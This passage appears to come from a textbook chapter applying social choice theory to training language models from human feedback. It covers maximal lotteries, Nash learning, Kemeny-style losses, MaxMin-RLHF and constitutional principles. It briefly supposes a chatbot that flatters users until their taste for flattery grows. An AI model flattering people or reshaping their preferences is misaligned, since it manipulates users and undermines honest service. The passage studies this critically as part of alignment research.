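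In the previous section's example, 60 per cent of annotators rank the options A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by a margin of 0.2, so the maximal lottery gives A all the probability, whereas the Borda count picks B. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others in a majority vote, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability.

Condorcet's three villagers have no such option. The forest beats the pasture, the pasture beats the quarry and the quarry beats the forest, all by a margin of 1/3, so each option gets a probability of one third. Any other lottery would lose on average to at least one option. For example, if the forest had 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each, the quarry would have an average margin of 0.5 × 1/3 − 0.25 × 1/3 = 1/12 over that lottery.

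Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, reach such lotteries through game theory. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. Two players each give a response, and each player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response to the other player's. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own mix of responses. With A, B and C, both players always give A. With the villagers' options, the game works like rock-paper-scissors. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the equilibrium is the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses pick one at random.

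Nash learning depends less than RLHF on which pairs annotators compare. Under RLHF, A overtakes B if annotators compare the two often enough. In Nash learning, a preference model trained on enough comparisons of A with B predicts a 60 per cent preference for A, however often C appears elsewhere in the data.

Small changes in the population also affect the Nash equilibrium less than they affect the result of RLHF. In an example from Munos and colleagues, there are three possible responses and three types of people. Type 1 prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 prefers response 1 to response 3, and type 3 prefers response 3 to response 2. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs, and types 2 and 3 are equally common. RLHF trains the language model to give only response 1 if type 1 makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and only response 2 if type 1 makes up slightly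 more. The Nash equilibrium hardly changes. When type 1 makes up 32 per cent, responses 1 and 2 each have a probability of 34 per cent and response 3 has a probability of 32 per cent.

Maximal lotteries satisfy Weak Pareto if each person's preferences are transitive. When everyone prefers x to y, x beats y and does at least as well as y against every other option, so moving y's probability to x can only improve a lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that no other probabilistic rule meets Arrow's main conditions when we adapt them to lotteries. This doesn't contradict Arrow's own theorem, which is about rules that produce a transitive ranking of the options, because a lottery is not such a ranking. The adapted independence condition is also weaker than Arrow's. Removing an option that had no probability leaves the lottery unchanged, but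 removing the quarry raises the forest's probability from one third to one.

Adding exact copies of a response does not affect the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are. Suppose that 101 of 200 people prefer A to B, so A gets all the probability. We then add A′, a paraphrase of A. Ninety-nine people rank the responses A′, A, B, another 99 rank them B, A′, A, and the last two rank them A, B, A′. A beats B by two votes, B beats A′ by two votes, and A′ beats A by 196. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B now gets 98 per cent. A and B were almost tied before, but adding the paraphrase still reversed the chatbot's behaviour.

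Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested their method on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, by training it to name a favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 comparisons by a population in which three in five people ranked blue first, then red, then green, and two in five ranked red first, then green, then blue. After RLHF the model almost always answered red, although most people put blue first. After training with a Nash-type method it almost always answered blue. When green was not an option, both methods produced blue. With cyclic preferences, RLHF settled on one colour, green, while the Nash-type method produced each colour about a third of the time. The experiment confirms the theory for one-word answers to a single prompt, which is very different from what chatbots do.

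Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on a more realistic task, summarising texts, with a larger language model as the judge. Their best variant beat RLHF in 59.8 per cent of comparisons. A version that trained only against itself won 48.9 per cent, and one that trained only against the original model won 14.8 per cent. They do not claim that Nash learning is better, because the two approaches rely on different learned models whose quality also affects the result. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simple self-play and adds a step to stabilise it.

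### When the minority cares more

Giving A all the probability follows the 60 per cent who rank it first, but it may still be the worse choice.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the 60 per cent | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40 per cent | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.2 |

The majority barely prefers A to B, while the minority strongly prefers B. If the majority valued B at 0.1 instead, B's average would fall to 0.46 and A would be better. The rankings are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can choose correctly in both. For the same reason, the maximal lottery, like the Borda count, leaves the Pell Grants out of the college chatbot's answer.

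Nash learning does have an advantage in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues report that its distortion is at most about β/2 when β is large, the lowest bound any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. This guarantee holds even with a penalty for moving away from the original model, if the comparison is with the best model that stays equally close. But it weakens as β rises and people choose more consistently, because consistent choices show which response people prefer but very little about how strongly they prefer it.

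### Changing the loss or the data

A developer can also keep the reward model and fit it differently. The Soft Kemeny loss, which An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose, is

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ)),

where Δ is the score of the response that the annotator chose minus the score of the other one, and τ is a small positive number. The loss is close to 0 if the model agrees with the annotator and close to 1 if it disagrees, so the total is approximately the number of disagreements. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements.

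For our annotators, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 40 per cent of people about A and B and 40 per cent about A and C, or 0.8 disagreements per person. The ranking B, A, C contradicts 60 per cent and 40 per cent on the same pairs, or 1.0 per person, so the Kemeny rule chooses A, B, C. The rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, because moving that option to the top can only reduce disagreements. This holds even if annotators compare some pairs more often than others. The rule satisfies Weak Pareto but not independence. For Condorcet's villagers, three rankings tie, and training has to choose one.

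An and colleagues also propose a Soft Copeland loss, meant to rank responses by how many majority contests they win. Their proofs cover only a single pair of responses or scores that are already fixed, so they don't establish which ranking results when the model fits several responses at once. Once the scores are far apart, each pair's expected loss is proportional to its margin, so minimising the total gives the Kemeny ranking instead. Their table of axioms also lists Soft Kemeny as always choosing a Condorcet winner but not always a majority's first choice, which is impossible because any option that more than half of the people rank first is a Condorcet winner.

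In simulations with five, seven or nine options, the Bradley–Terry loss often missed the Condorcet winner when people judged by different standards, and Soft Kemeny always found it. An and colleagues did not train a language model. Soft Kemeny might make that harder, because its loss is almost flat where the reward model is confidently wrong, so training would barely correct those errors. The Bradley–Terry loss corrects them more strongly than any others.

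Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. They prove that linear reward models satisfy Weak Pareto under suitable assumptions if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses equally and the two responses in each comparison differ by the same total amount. In the example with detail and courtesy, 60 per cent of annotators like both features equally, and the rest dislike detail and are indifferent to courtesy. With such balanced data, the Bradley–Terry fit averages the annotators' weights after scaling each annotator's to the same length. Courtesy then gets a weight of about 0.42 and detail about 0.02, up to a common factor. The response that both groups preferred to c now scores above c, as Weak Pareto requires.

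Balanced data does not guarantee that the response the majority prefers will score higher. For example, adding one unit of detail and removing half a unit of courtesy improves a response for the 60 per cent but lowers its score. The proof also describes an idealised dataset, and it is unclear how closely developers could match it with real text.

### Helping the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies maximin to training. It fits a separate reward model to each group of people, then trains one language model to raise the lowest expected reward of any group, with the usual penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Apart from the penalty, this satisfies Weak Pareto, because if every group does better, so does the worst-served one. But it does not follow majority rule, since a small group counts as much as a large one.

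Maximin is difficult to apply here, as the theory of interpersonal comparisons implies, because it compares levels of utility between people, while pairwise choices reveal only differences between one person's or group's scores. Suppose that wealthy and poorer students both score the answer without Pell Grants at 0. Wealthy students score the answer that mentions the grants at −1 and poorer students score it at 10, so maximin leaves the grants out. If we add 10 to all of the wealthy students' scores, their choices do not change. But the lowest score is then 0 without the grants and 9 with them, so maximin includes the grants. Someone therefore has to choose the starting level for each group, and that choice can change which answer maximin selects.

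Asking each person more than once would reveal more about how strongly people feel. If two responses each win half of their comparisons, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal groups may have strong opposing preferences. Asking each person again can distinguish these cases, because indifferent people often contradict themselves. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under mild structural conditions, to identify how common each type of person is. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strong their preferences are.

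Developers can also avoid settling on one compromise by training several models and letting users choose between them, showing several answers side by side, or adapting a model to each person. But users of a personalized model may see mainly what confirms their existing views.

### When a principle is a direct term

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a language model using comparisons that follow a written list of principles. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, describes a method that turns rules into simple features of a response, such as whether a refusal uses judgemental language, and fits a safety reward to those features. The developer combines this reward with a reward model trained only for helpfulness. Under one simplified rule for requests that the chatbot should refuse, a short apology with a statement that it cannot help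 scores 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. A response loses a point for each undesirable quality, and any response with disallowed content scores 1.

In the simplest case, such a combination has the form

score = r + kh,

where r is the score learned from annotators, h measures how well the response follows a principle, and k is the principle's weight. This resembles an extended social welfare function, with r in place of the utilities and kh as a possible direct term.

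Suppose every rater prefers a flattering answer to an honest one by 0.5, and a fixed principle gives honesty a weight of 1. The flattering answer scores 0.5 and the honest one scores 1. If the original model gave both equally often and the penalty strength λ is 0.1, training at its theoretical optimum makes the honest answer e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the flattering one. Without the principle, the flattering answer would be more likely by the same factor.

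But the weight of 1 has no fixed meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters pick the flattering answer 62 per cent of the time. If they preferred it just as mildly but picked it 99 per cent of the time, the gap would be about 4.6, and the flattering answer would score higher than the honest one even with the weight added. The learned scores measure how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much the choice matters to them. A strict rule against dishonest answers would avoid this problem, but it would allow no exceptions, however small the lie or large the benefit.

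As with merit goods, the formula does not show whether the honesty term is direct. It is direct only if the developer would keep it even for raters who know that the flattering answer is false and still prefer it on reflection.

Curious raters might prefer a full answer to a question about how to make poison, but the potential victims would not. If r reflects only the raters' preferences, a rule against giving such help works like a direct term. If the social welfare function also includes the victims' utilities, their interests can justify the rule without a direct term. Many safety rules are of this kind, so a written principle need not treat anything as good apart from its effects on people.

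If its assumptions hold for chatbots too, Kaplow and Shavell's theorem suggests that a term in the score that counts something other than the raters' preferences can overrule a unanimous preference, as honesty does in the example. If two answers are equally honest, the honesty terms cancel, and the raters' preferences determine which answer scores higher.

Direct terms can also enter through the annotators. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* describes researchers writing labelling instructions specific enough for different annotators to reach the same judgement. An annotator who follows such instructions reports what the rule requires, which may not be what she prefers. A developer who treats her choices as her preferences would overlook a direct term already in the data.

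### Reasons to go beyond preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), reject the view that human preferences are the basic standard for AI systems. On that view, a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and one serving many people should do the same for their aggregate preferences. They note that even its supporters acknowledge problems with aggregation, antisocial preferences and changing preferences. Better voting rules address only the aggregation problem. If every rater enjoys jokes at the expense of a group with no raters, the Borda count, the Kemeny rule and the maximal lottery all favour the jokes.

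Changing preferences are a particular problem for a chatbot because it can help cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so checking whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects people's agency or shapes what they want. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users for a year, and their preference for flattery grows from 0.5 to 1.5. A developer who looks only at preferences will count this as an improvement because the users now like the answers more.

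A principle with a fixed weight offers limited protection. If the developer refits the reward model after that year, flattery outscores honesty by 1.5 to 1. The principle works best if it is in place before the chatbot has changed anyone's tastes.

These arguments show that current preferences can be a poor guide, but that alone is not a reason to value honesty in itself. As with the women's school, one could instead correct the preferences by using those people would have if they had not spent a year being flattered.

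### Who chooses the principles?

Somebody has to choose each principle and its weight, as with the 3 for the forest. Writing the principles down makes part of this choice visible. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers Constitutional AI more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate a list of principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. Anthropic drew many of its original principles from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But a list of principles doesn't settle conflicts between them. If one principle requires honesty and another requires kindness, someone still has to decide between them when a user shares a bad poem.

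*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) let members of the public help write the list of principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), participants proposed guidelines for an AI system's behaviour and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, then trained and tested a model. The four people who designed the project also did the rewriting, so the public did not have full control over the final text.

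*Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the resulting model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, or better. This encouraging result suggests that public input need not make a model worse, but it does not show that the public chose the right principles. The model's overall performance is also weak evidence about any single principle, and *C3AI* notes that earlier research had not examined how closely models follow specific ones.

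*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also points out that choosing principles by vote involves a kind of majority rule. If a simple majority decides each principle separately and the same 60 per cent of participants agree on everything, they choose the whole list and the other 40 per cent choose nothing. Requiring some support from every group would prevent this, but it would also let a small group block a principle nearly everyone else wants. Voting on principles therefore raises the same aggregation problems as voting on answers.

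It still makes sense to ask about both, because a user may enjoy flattery when she shows a chatbot her poem and yet vote for honesty when asked how chatbots should behave. Musgrave thought that people could, after deliberation, endorse policies they would not choose as consumers, and a vote on principles might record such a judgement. If it does, the honesty term comes from the same people whose choices it overrules. But if their utilities already cover how they think chatbots should behave, adding an honesty term counts that conviction twice, as it did for the villagers who valued the forest out of conviction.
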